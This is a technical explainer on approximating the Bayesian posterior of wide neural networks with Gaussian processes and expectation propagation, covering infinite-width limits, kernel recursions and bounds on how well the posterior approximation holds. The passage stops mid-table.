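# Gaussian-process approximation of the Bayesian posterior of neural networks, and expectation propagation for classification

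## What is being approximated: the posterior over functions

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine which function it computes, until that function reproduces a set of examples. Modern networks have far more weights than examples, so a huge number of different functions would fit the examples equally well, and most of them would do no better than guessing on new inputs. One way to reason about which function a network will end up with is to put a probability distribution on functions and condition it on the examples, which gives the Bayesian posterior. Nobody can compute this posterior for a network of practical size. When the layers are very wide, however, the distribution over functions comes close to a Gaussian process, for which exact formulas exist. In classification, one step has no exact formula, so researchers approximate it with expectation propagation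 (EP). They use the resulting estimates mostly to study why trained networks generalise, meaning why they do well on inputs that were not in the training set.

### Weights, outputs and labels

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained a network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, a set-up typical of the field. They used 10,000 training images from MNIST, a standard collection of digits. Each image consists of 784 pixel values, which pass through two hidden layers of 1,024 units each. A unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero (the "ReLU" rule). A final weighted sum produces a single real number, the latent output f(x). The predicted label is the sign of f(x), with +1 meaning "odd" and −1 meaning "even". The network has about 1.85 million weights.

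Training starts from random weights and lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the latent outputs match the training labels. Two losses matter here:

- squared loss, the sum over the training set of (f(x) − y)²
- cross-entropy, the sum over the training set of log(1 + exp(−y f(x)))

The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a few training examples at a time and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers their loss. Mingard and colleagues normally stopped a run once the network classified every training example correctly.

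A network can label every training point correctly and still have nonzero cross-entropy loss. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, point out that scaling up the weights of one layer in a ReLU network scales up the latent outputs without changing any predicted label. If the network already classifies its training data correctly, this pushes the cross-entropy towards zero. So it makes sense to compare networks by their predicted labels rather than by their weights or loss.

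### The prior: what random weights produce

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) introduced the term parameter-function map for the map from a network's weights θ to the function f_θ it computes. Many settings of the weights give the same function. So that they can count functions, experimenters fix a finite set of inputs, usually the training set S plus a small test set, and treat a function as its labelling of those inputs. Two networks that agree on all of these inputs count as one function, even if they differ on all others.

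The prior P(f) is the probability that randomly drawn weights produce the labelling f:

$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}\{f_\theta = f\}\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

Here p(θ) is the distribution of the random weights, normally a Gaussian like the one used to initialise training, and the indicator is 1 when θ produces f and 0 otherwise.

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how uneven P(f) can be. Take f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with two weights drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The weight vector then points in a uniformly random direction, and an input gets the label +1 exactly when that direction lies within 90° of it. Put input a at 0°, b at 90° and c at 30°. There are eight conceivable labellings of (a, b, c), and their probabilities are:

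| Labelling of (a, b, c) | Probability | Same for the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| + + + | 1/4 | − − − |
| + − + | 1/6 | − + − |
| + − − | 1/12 | − + + |
| + + − | 0 | − − + |

The last row is empty because c lies between a and b, and no straight line through the origin can separate it from both.

Larger networks have even more lopsided priors. Valle Pérez and colleagues took a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units, which has 128 possible inputs and 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible labellings. They drew up to 10^10 random weight settings and counted how often each labelling came up. A curve fitted to these counts gives a range of about 39 orders of magnitude for P(f), and the labellings that came up often were all simple. Replacing Gaussian weights with uniform ones made little difference. But in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard,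 Rees and colleagues (2023) weakened the preference for simple functions by replacing ReLU with a smooth unit (tanh) and widening the weight distribution. The trained networks then generalised markedly worse on simple targets.

### The posterior: keep only the draws that fit

Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior:

$$P_B(f\mid S) = \frac{P(S\mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S)}$$

P(S|f) is the likelihood, the probability of the training labels if f is the true function. In the simplest case, it equals 1 if f gets every training label right and 0 otherwise. P(S) is the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence. With this likelihood, P(S) is the total prior probability of the functions that fit the training set, or equivalently the probability that a network with random weights gets every training label right.

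In the two-weight example, suppose the training data are a = + and b = −, and c is the test input. Only two labellings fit these data, one with c = + and prior probability 1/6, the other with c = − and prior probability 1/12, so P(S) = 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4. The posterior probability that c is + is (1/6)/(1/4) = 2/3. The two labellings have the same relative odds as before, two to one. In general, among functions that fit the data, every difference in posterior probability comes from the prior.

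Guess and Check samples exactly from this distribution by drawing random weights until the network fits every training label. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) write it out as a formal algorithm in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* and treat it as equivalent to posterior sampling.

### Why nobody runs the recipe at scale

On average the recipe needs 1/P(S) draws per success, which is four in the toy example. On real data the number of draws quickly becomes impractical because it grows exponentially with the number of training images. Peleg and Hein ran the recipe on two-class image problems and, for this reason, stopped at 32 training images in most of their experiments. For comparison, coin flips would match all 32 labels about once in 4 billion tries.

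Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(S) for a network with one hidden layer on 10,000 images from a two-class version of MNIST, and used it to compute an error bound of 0.169. Working backwards from that bound gives a P(S) of very roughly 10^−800. Coin flips would match all the labels with probability 10^−3010, so a random network is far more likely than chance to fit the data, but no computer could draw enough random networks to find one that does. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates that random initial weights have a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing on a network that behaves almost exactly like one particular trained language model with 31 million weights.

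Better sampling methods help only to a point. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used a method from statistical physics, a random walk through weight space that favours rare regions, and reached 600 training images in ten classes. They had to restrict every weight to +1 or −1, and the longest run took 645 hours on a multi-GPU workstation. They estimated what share of the weight settings that fit the training data had each level of test accuracy, which is a coarser quantity than the probability of any one labelling.

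The test set creates a separate obstacle. A hundred test images with two classes allow 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, labellings, so the average labelling that fits the training data has posterior probability 2^−100. Even if drawing posterior samples took no compute, a million samples would probably miss any particular labelling much rarer than one in a million. Mingard and colleagues note that doubling the test set roughly squares the number of samples needed.

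Theorists can still prove results about the posterior. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) study weights drawn uniformly from all those that fit the data, though they concede that no one could feasibly implement such a learner. They show that if some small network of width w and depth d explains the data, then a random fitting network of width W and depth D errs on new inputs at a rate of order wdWD/n for n examples, up to logarithmic factors. But such a bound doesn't give a number for a particular labelling on a particular dataset, which is what the Gaussian-process approach aims to provide.

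### Gaussian vectors and Gaussian processes

A list of random numbers is a Gaussian vector if every weighted sum of its entries follows a normal distribution. Its means and covariances determine its distribution. If the means are zero and the covariance matrix K is invertible, the probability density at a vector **f** is proportional to exp(−½ **f**ᵀK⁻¹**f**).

A Gaussian process extends this from lists to functions. Rasmussen and Williams (2006, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, chapter *Regression*) define it as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which are jointly Gaussian. For a random function f, the variables are its values at all possible inputs. The process is specified by the mean of f(x) at each input x, usually zero, and the kernel K(x, x′), which is the covariance of f(x) and f(x′) for each pair of inputs.

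The two-weight network is already a Gaussian process, because its latent output is a weighted sum of normal variables. Its kernel is the inner product of the two inputs. Since a, b and c have unit length, each output has variance 1, and the covariances are 0 for a and b, 0.87 for a and c, and 0.5 for b and c. Two weights determine all three outputs, so f(c) always equals 0.87 f(a) + 0.5 f(b), which also explains why the labelling + + − has probability zero.

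As its hidden layers widen, a neural network approaches a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the architecture, though it is not exactly one at any finite width. Treating the network as a Gaussian process removes the weights from the calculation. For the odd-and-even network, it replaces an integral over 1.85 million weights with one over a Gaussian vector with 10,100 entries, one for each training or test image, and P(S) becomes the probability that 10,000 of those entries have the right signs. Rasmussen and Williams also describe the posterior as what is left after drawing functions from the prior and rejecting those that disagree with the data. They call this inefficient and use a formula instead. If the data are exact values of f, conditioning a Gaussian vector on some of its entries gives another Gaussian vector.

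### Reading a loss as a likelihood

The formula needs values of f, and classification data supply only signs. To see what people do about this, it helps to connect the all-or-nothing likelihood to the smooth losses used in training. If the probability of the training labels given the weights is proportional to exp(−L(θ)), where L is the loss summed over the training set, then Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\theta\mid S) \propto p(\theta)\, e^{-L(\theta)}$$

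The recipe changes only slightly: keep a draw with probability exp(−L) where before it was a flat yes or no.

Squared loss corresponds to Gaussian noise. If each training target y is the latent output f(x) plus normal noise of variance σ², the negative log density of y is (f(x) − y)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Cross-entropy corresponds to class probabilities. If the label y is +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−f(x))) and −1 otherwise, the negative log probability of the observed label is log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), which is the cross-entropy.

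Cross-entropy and squared loss score outputs differently. For an image labelled +1, the cross-entropy loss is 0.13 at a latent output of 2 and 0.69 at an output of 0, which favors neither label. The squared loss is 1 in both cases, because 2 and 0 are equally far from the target. The Gaussian noise model behind squared loss is a strange model of a label that can only be +1 or −1, but combined with a Gaussian prior it gives a Gaussian posterior, which a computer can sample directly. Multiplying the latent output by a larger and larger factor before converting it to a probability makes the cross-entropy model approach the step likelihood, the all-or-nothing rule that gives 1 if the sign matches the label and 0 if not.

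P_B(f|S) can therefore mean two different posteriors. For networks trained with squared loss, Mingard and colleagues used the Gaussian-noise posterior and thresholded its samples to get labels. For networks trained with cross-entropy, they used the posterior under the step likelihood, which required EP.

### The chain of replacements

An EP estimate of the probability of a labelling stands at the end of a chain that starts with a trained network.

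| Object | Where its probability for a labelling f comes from |
|---|---|
| Trained network | Train from many random starting points and count how often f results: P_SGD(f\|S) |
| Bayesian neural network | Draw random weights and keep the draws that fit: P_B(f\|S) |
| Gaussian process | Replace the finite network by its infinitely wide limit |
| EP estimate | Replace the step likelihood by Gaussian factors, and compute P(f)/P(S) |

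Valle Pérez and colleagues set out these replacements as separate assumptions in 2018. Based on evidence from small systems, they called the Gaussian process a very good model of finite networks and the other two steps reasonably good. Their fourth assumption, that the theorem converting P(S) into an error bound is tight, matters only when using that bound.

Each replacement can fail even if the others hold. Training may find some of the functions that fit the data more often than their share of weight space would predict. Scherlis and Belrose judge the literal claim that training samples from the Bayesian posterior "likely false" for real networks, though they defend weaker versions of it. Peleg and Hein's experiments isolate this step because they used finite networks, with no Gaussian process or EP. With 16 training images, the SGD-trained networks reached 96.3% test accuracy, against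 about 83% for the randomly drawn ones. The infinite-width limit may describe random networks well but be inaccurate for the tiny fraction of them that fit thousands of training images. EP can also give inaccurate probabilities for the Gaussian process, even if the Gaussian process matches the network perfectly. Valle Pérez and colleagues saw signs that EP overestimates probabilities.

This makes a comparison between P_SGD and the EP estimate hard to interpret. A disagreement could come from any step in the chain, and although agreement most likely means that all the steps are roughly sound, it could also come from two errors that cancel. Squared loss gives a cleaner test because the Gaussian-process posterior then needs no EP, but it implies a likelihood that few people would choose for classification.

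## How infinitely wide networks become Gaussian processes

In the two-weight network, fixed numbers multiply the normal weights, so the latent outputs are exactly Gaussian. With a hidden layer, the output weights multiply the random values of the hidden units, and a product of two random numbers is generally not normal even if both numbers are. Wide networks still come close to a Gaussian process because their output is the sum of very many such products.

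### One hidden layer

Neal (1994), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, showed that a network with one hidden layer has a sensible limit as the number of hidden units n goes to infinity. Write the network as

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j\,h_j(x), \qquad h_j(x) = \varphi(u_j\cdot x + a_j)$$

Here φ is the function each unit applies to its weighted sum, such as ReLU. Unit j has incoming weights u_j, a bias a_j (the constant it adds) and an output weight v_j, and b is the output bias. All of these are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The incoming weights have the same distribution for every unit, the biases have variance σ_b², and the output weights have variance σ_w²/n.

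Now fix one input x. The n terms v_j h_j(x) are independent, since no two hidden units share a weight, and identically distributed. Each has mean zero, because v_j has mean zero and does not depend on h_j(x), and each has finite variance, at least for the usual choices of φ. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of their sum approaches a normal distribution as n grows. The output bias is already normal, so the distribution of f(x) also approaches a normal distribution.

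The factor 1/n in the variance of the output weights keeps the limit finite. Each of the n terms in the output sum has variance (σ_w²/n)·E[h(x)²], so their sum has variance σ_w²·E[h(x)²] at any width. If the weights had a fixed variance, the typical size of the output would grow like √n.

A Gaussian process also requires the outputs at several inputs to be jointly Gaussian. Collect the contributions of unit j to the outputs at x₁, …, x_m into a vector. These vectors are again independent across units and identically distributed, so the multivariate version of the theorem applies and the m outputs approach a Gaussian vector. Within one vector the entries do depend on each other, because a single unit with a single set of weights responds to all the inputs. That dependence survives in the limit as covariance:

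$$K(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[h(x)\,h(x')]$$

The expectation is over one unit's random incoming weights and bias. In *Computing with infinite networks*, Williams pointed out that Neal had proved that the limit exists but had not given the covariance function needed to use it. Williams derived that function for certain kinds of unit.

The Gaussian limit depends on the output weights having finite variance. Neal's slides *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) also cover output weights drawn from a Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance. If the scale of these weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the network still has a limit, but it isn't Gaussian. Some hidden units keep a large influence on the output however wide the layer becomes, whereas with Gaussian weights the influence of each unit becomes negligible. Neal notes that there is no feasible way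 to do inference directly with the non-Gaussian limit. Direct inference is feasible with the Gaussian limit, which is most of its practical appeal.

### More than one hidden layer

In a deeper network, the weighted sums that feed the second hidden layer are the outputs of a network with one hidden layer. Once the first layer is infinitely wide, these sums are jointly Gaussian. The sums for different units are uncorrelated because each unit has separate incoming weights, and uncorrelated variables that are jointly Gaussian are independent. The units of the second layer are therefore independent and identically distributed, so the argument for one layer applies again.

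*Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) turned this into an induction over layers. It lets the first layer's width go to infinity, then the second's, and so on, so the input to each layer is already a Gaussian process when that layer's width goes to infinity. With a finite first layer, this is no longer guaranteed. All the units of the second layer take their input from the same n random values, so they are slightly dependent, and the ordinary central limit theorem doesn't apply to their sum.

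Real networks usually have layers of similar width, so the more relevant limit is the one in which all the widths grow together. The layer-by-layer argument doesn't cover this case, because at any finite width the input to a layer is only approximately normal, and the speed at which it becomes normal could affect the layers above. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) explain this problem in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* and prove that the limit still holds. Their theorem covers any fixed number of hidden layers, whose widths may grow at very different rates, and any continuous φ that satisfies |φ(z)| ≤ c + k|z| for some constants c and k. ReLU and the sigmoid satisfy this condition, but an exponential unit violates it and can produce sums too heavy-tailed for the theorem. The proof uses a central limit theorem for exchangeable variables, which need not be independent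 but whose joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered, as is true of the units in a layer.

Lee and colleagues also give a second derivation, in an appendix, which makes it easier to see what goes wrong at finite width. Suppose someone has already drawn all the weights below the output, so that the values h_j(x) of the last hidden layer are fixed. The latent outputs are then sums of normal output weights times fixed numbers, just as in the two-weight network. They form an exactly Gaussian vector at any width, with covariance

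$$\hat K(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j(x)\,h_j(x')$$

This covariance is random because it depends on the hidden weights. The prior of a finite network is therefore a mixture of Gaussians, with a slightly different covariance matrix for each draw of the hidden weights. Since K̂ is an average over n units, its variance shrinks like 1/n, and the mixture approaches a single Gaussian with covariance K as n grows.

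### The kernel recursion

The kernel of a deep network follows from applying the one-layer formula repeatedly. For inputs with d coordinates and first-layer weights of variance σ_w²/d, the weighted sums entering the first hidden layer have covariance

$$K^{0}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\frac{x\cdot x'}{d}$$

and each hidden layer then changes the kernel according to

$$K^{l}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(z)\,\varphi(z')\big]$$

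where z and z′ are jointly normal with mean zero, variances K^{l−1}(x,x) and K^{l−1}(x′,x′), and covariance K^{l−1}(x,x′). A network with L hidden layers has the kernel K^L. For any pair of inputs the calculation carries just three numbers from one layer to the next, two variances and a covariance. No weights appear in it, and no widths either.

The expectation is a two-dimensional integral. For units where this integral has no closed formula, Lee and colleagues rescale all inputs to the same length, so that the two variances are equal. They then tabulate the integral on a grid of variances and correlations, and interpolate in the table for every pair of inputs at every layer. They report that this usually takes less time than the matrix algebra that follows.

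For ReLU the integral has a closed form. Let s and s′ be the standard deviations of z and z′, and θ the angle whose cosine is their correlation:

$$K^{l}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,s\,s'\;\frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{2\pi}$$

The numerator of the fraction falls from π at θ = 0, where the two sums always agree, to zero at θ = 180°, where they always have opposite signs and ReLU sets one of them to zero. With σ_w² = 2 and no bias, K^l(x,x) equals K^{l−1}(x,x), because ReLU halves the average squared value and the factor of 2 cancels this.

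This is the arc-cosine kernel, which Cho and Saul published in 2009 in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* for use in classifiers without neural networks. The name comes from the simplest kernel in the family, 1 − θ/π, which corresponds to units that output only 0 or 1. Cho and Saul built deeper kernels by feeding the features of one kernel into the next. Matthews and colleagues object that this makes no sense as written, because there may be infinitely many features while the map is defined for finite input vectors, but they note that it still led to the correct recursion.

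### A worked example with three inputs

In a network without biases and with σ_w² = 2, three orthogonal inputs of squared length d/2 each have K⁰(x,x) = 2·(d/2)/d = 1. Since σ_w² = 2 preserves variances, every latent output has variance 1 at any depth, and only the correlation between outputs changes with depth.

Without a hidden layer the correlation is 0, because the inputs are orthogonal. With one hidden layer, the formula at θ = 90° gives 2/(2π) × (1 + 0) = 1/π ≈ 0.318. We can also calculate this directly. Orthogonal inputs make z and z′ independent, and the ReLU of a standard normal variable averages 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, so the correlation is 2 × 0.399² ≈ 0.318. It is positive because ReLU units never output a negative number, so when a unit is active for two inputs, its output weight pushes both latent outputs in the same direction.

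For the second hidden layer, θ is the angle whose cosine is 0.318, or 71.4°. The formula gives (0.948 + 1.895 × 0.318)/π ≈ 0.494. More layers continue the trend:

| Hidden layers | Correlation between two latent outputs | Chance that the two outputs have the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.318 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.494 | 66% |
| 3 | 0.605 | 71% |
| 4 | 0.681 | 74% |

The last column is 1 − θ/π, computed from the correlation in the same row. A network with two hidden layers thus has the covariance matrix

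$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.494 & 0.494\\ 0.494 & 1 & 0.494\\ 0.494 & 0.494 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Later calculations round 0.494 to 1/2.

After ten hidden layers the correlation reaches 0.87. According to Lee and colleagues, the correlation between any two inputs in a ReLU network tends to 1 with depth, whatever the variances of the weights and biases. The data can influence predictions only through differences between kernel entries. In very deep kernels these differences become too small for the computer's arithmetic to represent, and test accuracy falls to the level of guessing.

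### Convolutional networks and other architectures

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image. Each of its many channels has its own weights, and the number of channels plays the role of the width. Garriga-Alonso, Aitchison and Rasmussen (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks as shallow Gaussian processes*, and Novak and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian convolutional neural networks with many channels are Gaussian processes*, extended the limit to convolutional networks. The recursion has the same form, but it now computes covariances between position p in one image and position p′ in another, and averages them over the patch of positions that feeds each unit.

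In a network that ends in an ordinary fully connected layer, the final weights at different positions are independent, so only covariances between the same position in both images contribute to the kernel. For a pair of 32-by-32 images, that is 1,024 numbers per layer. The kernel is also the same whether positions share weights or each has its own. Many practical networks, however, average over positions near the end (pooling). The kernel then depends on covariances between all pairs of positions, about a million per pair of images, and the exact recursion takes a great deal of computation.

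Yang (2019), in *Wide Feedforward or Recurrent Neural Networks of Any Architecture are Gaussian Processes*, proved the Gaussian-process limit for nearly all other architectures in one theorem. Yang treats a network as a short program, called a tensor program, that combines matrix multiplications with functions applied to each coordinate separately. Any network that can be written this way, including recurrent networks, residual networks and networks with attention, has a Gaussian-process limit, but the kernel still has to be computed.

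Novak and colleagues get around this by sampling. Draw M networks with random weights, run the inputs through each of them, and average over the n units of the last hidden layer in all M networks:

$$\hat K(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Mn}\sum_{r=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j^{(r)}(x)\,h_j^{(r)}(x')$$

This is the random covariance K̂ from before, averaged over M networks. Its error is of order 1/√(Mn), as for any average of Mn random numbers. In the three-input example with one hidden layer, a single unit's contribution to the covariance has standard deviation 0.95, so averaging over 100 networks of 1,000 units gives the covariance, 0.318, to within about 0.003.

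With several hidden layers, the units within a network share the random layers beneath them, so they aren't fully independent. The random error keeps the same order if all layers are about equally wide, but the dependence adds a systematic error of order 1/n. Extra networks can't remove this error, though it matters only when M is as large as n. The estimate is also a sum of Mn rank-one terms, so its rank is at most Mn, and an invertible matrix for 10,100 images requires at least about 10,100 units in total.

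In *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) tested an error bound that depends on the marginal likelihood P(S), and hence on a Gaussian-process kernel, for 19 architectures, including the image networks ResNet50 and DenseNet121. They list as a potential weakness that their approach can't capture the effect of a network's width, which is expected because the infinite-width limit removes the width from the kernel.

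### How close networks of ordinary width come

In the example network, which has one hidden layer of 784 units, the variance of a latent output given the hidden weights is 1 ± 0.08, and the covariance between two outputs is 0.318 ± 0.034. The latent output is therefore a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which has slightly heavier tails than a single Gaussian. The average fourth power of a standard normal variable is 3. For a latent output of this kind of network, with L hidden layers of n units each, it is 3(1 + 5/n)^L, which is 3.04 for two layers of 784 units and 7.8 for ten layers of 50 units. A deeper network needs wider layers to stay equally close to the Gaussian limit.

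Matthews and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations. They passed ten random four-dimensional inputs through 2,000 random ReLU networks, drew 2,000 samples from the Gaussian process at the same inputs, and measured the distance between the two sets by comparing averages of many test functions. The distance fell as the layers got wider and rose as the network got deeper.

Mathematicians have since proved bounds on this gap. Most use the Wasserstein distance, which is the root-mean-square distance between draws from the two distributions when the draws are paired to be as close together as possible. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) collects the known results. On a fixed set of inputs, the distance is at most C/√n for networks of any depth, and a faster rate of 1/n holds if the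 kernel matrix is invertible. For one hidden layer, the paper gives an explicit formula for C, adapted from a theorem by Basteri and Trevisan. In the three-input example C is 5.5, so at 784 units the distance is at most 0.20, where each of the three outputs has standard deviation 1. The real distance is probably much smaller, because the kernel matrix in the example is invertible and the faster rate applies.

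Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs*, proved an error bound of order one over the square root of the width for tensor programs. The bound therefore applies to most of the networks that Yang's theorem covers, including convolutional ones.

All these constants depend on the inputs, which is a serious limitation here. Wiederhold and colleagues show that for m inputs and n units per layer, the bound grows like √(m/n) under favourable conditions, which they verify for units that apply a polynomial. The bound is therefore informative only if each layer has many more units than there are inputs. The odd-and-even network has 1,024 units per layer and 10,100 images, so even the favourable version of the bound, with its constant left out, is about 3. Dividing the error by √m gives a root-mean-square error per input and removes the growth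 with m. Wiederhold and colleagues use this to bound the gap between whole functions for networks with one hidden layer of polynomial units. But P(S) is the probability that thousands of outputs all have the right signs, and a small average error per output doesn't guarantee an accurate value for P(S).

The Gaussian-process approximation may be poor for large sets of inputs. Given the hidden weights, the odd-and-even network's outputs at 10,100 images have a covariance matrix K̂ of rank at most 1,025, one for each unit in the last hidden layer and one for the output bias. The limiting kernel matrix for the same images would normally have full rank, 10,100. K̂ as a whole may therefore be very different from its limit even if every entry is close. Averaging over the hidden weights removes some of this difference, but it is hard to tell from theory how much.

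Valle Pérez and colleagues compared the network and Gaussian-process priors over the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible labellings of ten random MNIST images. They drew 10 million random networks, each with two hidden layers of 784 ReLU units and σ_w = σ_b = 1, and 10 million samples from the corresponding Gaussian process, then counted how often each labelling came up in each set. The two frequencies agreed extremely well for both common and rare labellings. The researchers' check of EP also used ten MNIST images, but it tests a different approximation.

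The comparison is the best direct evidence that the Gaussian process gives the right P(f) at ordinary widths, but it was a fairly easy test. The graph includes only labellings that appeared in both samples, so it would omit any labelling that one method produced occasionally and the other never did. A labelling with probability one in a million appears about ten times in 10 million draws, give or take three, and this sampling noise can hide a moderate disagreement. The choice σ_b = 1 also makes agreement easier. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the recursion gives each latent output a variance between 1.75 and 2, and 1 of that comes from the output bias, which is exactly Gaussian at any width.

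Ten images are also far fewer than 784 units. The cases of interest have thousands of images and a probability P(S) hundreds of orders of magnitude smaller than 10 million draws can estimate. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, derive the neural network Gaussian process in the limit of many units and a limited number of training examples, so using it after conditioning on a large training set needs separate evidence.

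## Whether the limit survives conditioning on data

The theorems so far concern the prior. Using the Gaussian process to predict labels requires a second claim, that conditioning a wide network on training data gives nearly the same distribution as conditioning the Gaussian process on the same data. This doesn't obviously follow from the theorems about the prior, because two priors can agree closely overall while disagreeing about the few functions that fit the data.

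### Bounded continuous likelihoods

For a fixed training set, the second claim follows from the first under the mild condition that the likelihood ℓ is a bounded, continuous function of the latent outputs at the training inputs and is the same function at every width. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*.

Let P_n be the prior over functions of a network of width n, and P the Gaussian process. Take any bounded continuous function h of the outputs. Its average under the network's posterior is

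$$\mathbb{E}_n[h\mid S] = \frac{\int h\,\ell\;dP_n}{\int \ell\;dP_n}$$

The priors P_n converge to P, which by definition means that the average of every bounded continuous function under P_n tends to its average under P. The likelihood ℓ is bounded and continuous, and so is the product hℓ. The numerator and the denominator therefore both converge, and so does their ratio, as long as the limit of the denominator, the marginal likelihood P(S), is positive.

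The Gaussian noise model behind squared loss and the class probabilities behind cross-entropy both meet the condition. The result holds for any architecture whose prior converges. The limiting posterior is a Gaussian process only under the Gaussian noise model; with cross-entropy it is the prior Gaussian process reweighted by the likelihood. Posterior means and variances are averages of unbounded functions, so their convergence requires the extra assumption that the same averages converge under the prior.

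### The step likelihood

The step likelihood isn't continuous, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover it. But convergence in distribution also implies that P_n(A) tends to P(A) for every set A whose boundary has probability zero under P. Here A is the set of functions with the right sign at every training input. On its boundary, at least one training output is exactly zero, which has probability zero under the Gaussian process as long as every training output has positive variance. The network's P(S) therefore converges to that of the Gaussian process. The probability of any labelling of the training and test inputs together converges in the same way, and so does any posterior probability, because it is a ratio of two such probabilities.

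The ratio is also defined only if P(S) is positive. An invertible kernel matrix guarantees this, because the Gaussian density is then positive everywhere and every pattern of signs has positive probability. The two-weight network has a singular kernel matrix for a, b and c, and we can't condition on the labelling + + − because it has probability zero. The requirement is easy to meet for real data. Celli and Peccati (2025) note in *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks* that with ReLU, or any other continuous unit that isn't a polynomial, the matrix is invertible whenever the inputs are all distinct and the network has biases. Without biases, no input may be a multiple of another.

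### How weak the guarantee is

These results describe the limit of infinite width with the data held fixed. To apply them to a network of 1,024 units, we need to bound the gap between its posterior and the Gaussian process's posterior in terms of the gap between their priors.

The convenient measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose it equals e for the two priors. Let A be the event that a function fits the training labels, so P(A) = P(S), and let B be any event about the test labels. Then

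$$|P_n(B\mid A)-P(B\mid A)| \;\le\; \frac{|P_n(A\cap B)-P(A\cap B)|}{P(A)} + P_n(B\mid A)\,\frac{|P_n(A)-P(A)|}{P(A)} \;\le\; \frac{2e}{P(S)}$$

Sprungk proved a bound of this kind in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019). In *A Global Lipschitz Stability Perspective for Understanding Approximate Approaches* (2025), Wang and Gorodetsky halved it to e/P(S), assuming only that the likelihood is bounded, as the step likelihood is.

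The bound e/P(S) cannot be improved in general. In the two-weight example, P(S) is 1/4 and the posterior probability that c is + is 2/3. Moving 0.01 of prior probability from the labelling + − + to + − − gives a prior that differs from the original by e = 0.01 in total variation. The posterior probability then falls from 0.667 to 0.627, a change of 0.04, which is exactly e/P(S).

With four hundred or ten thousand training examples, dividing by P(S) makes the bound useless at any practical width. Celli and Peccati proved that the total variation distance between the outputs of a network of width n and their Gaussian limit is at most D/n, where D depends on the inputs but not on n, and that the rate 1/n is the best possible. If the marginal likelihood P(S) for 10,000 MNIST images is 10^−800, dividing D/n by P(S) gives a bound that exceeds 1, and so is vacuous, until the width reaches something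 like 10^800.

Other versions of the bound have the same defect. *Gaussian Processes as Approximations of Random Neural Networks* (Trevisan, 2023) bounds the Wasserstein distance between the posteriors by C/√n for likelihoods without jumps or arbitrarily steep slopes. C contains the reciprocal of the product of the two marginal likelihoods, so it is even larger. Celli and Peccati showed that the faster rate of 1/n also holds for the posterior, in total variation and for bounded continuous likelihoods, again with a constant that depends on the data.

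A better proof may not remove the factor. In *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, Cvetković and Lie (2025) also proved lower bounds, for likelihoods that are never exactly zero, and concluded that posteriors in general become more sensitive to changes in the prior as the marginal likelihood shrinks. But their result concerns arbitrary changes to a prior, and replacing a finite network with its Gaussian process is a particular change that may be mild.

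### Typical error and worst-case error

The worst case occurs only if the whole discrepancy e falls on the tiny set of functions that fit the data. The accuracy of the posterior depends on the relative error of the prior within that set. If the Gaussian process overestimated the probability of every labelling that fits the data by a factor of 10^50, the factor would cancel and the posterior would be exactly right. If the factor varied by 10% between these labellings, the posterior probabilities would be off by roughly 10%. Total variation distance controls neither the size of these factors nor their variation.

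For a single output one can see how relative error behaves. Celli (2026), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Edgeworth Expansions for Multivariate Neural Network Outputs*, computes corrections to the Gaussian limit with an Edgeworth expansion, a series that multiplies the Gaussian density by polynomials built from the distribution's higher moments. For a network with one hidden ReLU layer, no biases and an output variance of 1, the density with the first correction is

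$$p(y) \approx \phi(y)\left[1+\frac{5}{8n}\,(y^4-6y^2+3)\right]$$

where φ is the standard normal density. At 1,024 units the total variation distance from the Gaussian is about 0.0009. The relative error depends on y:

| Latent output y | Network's density relative to the Gaussian |
|---|---|
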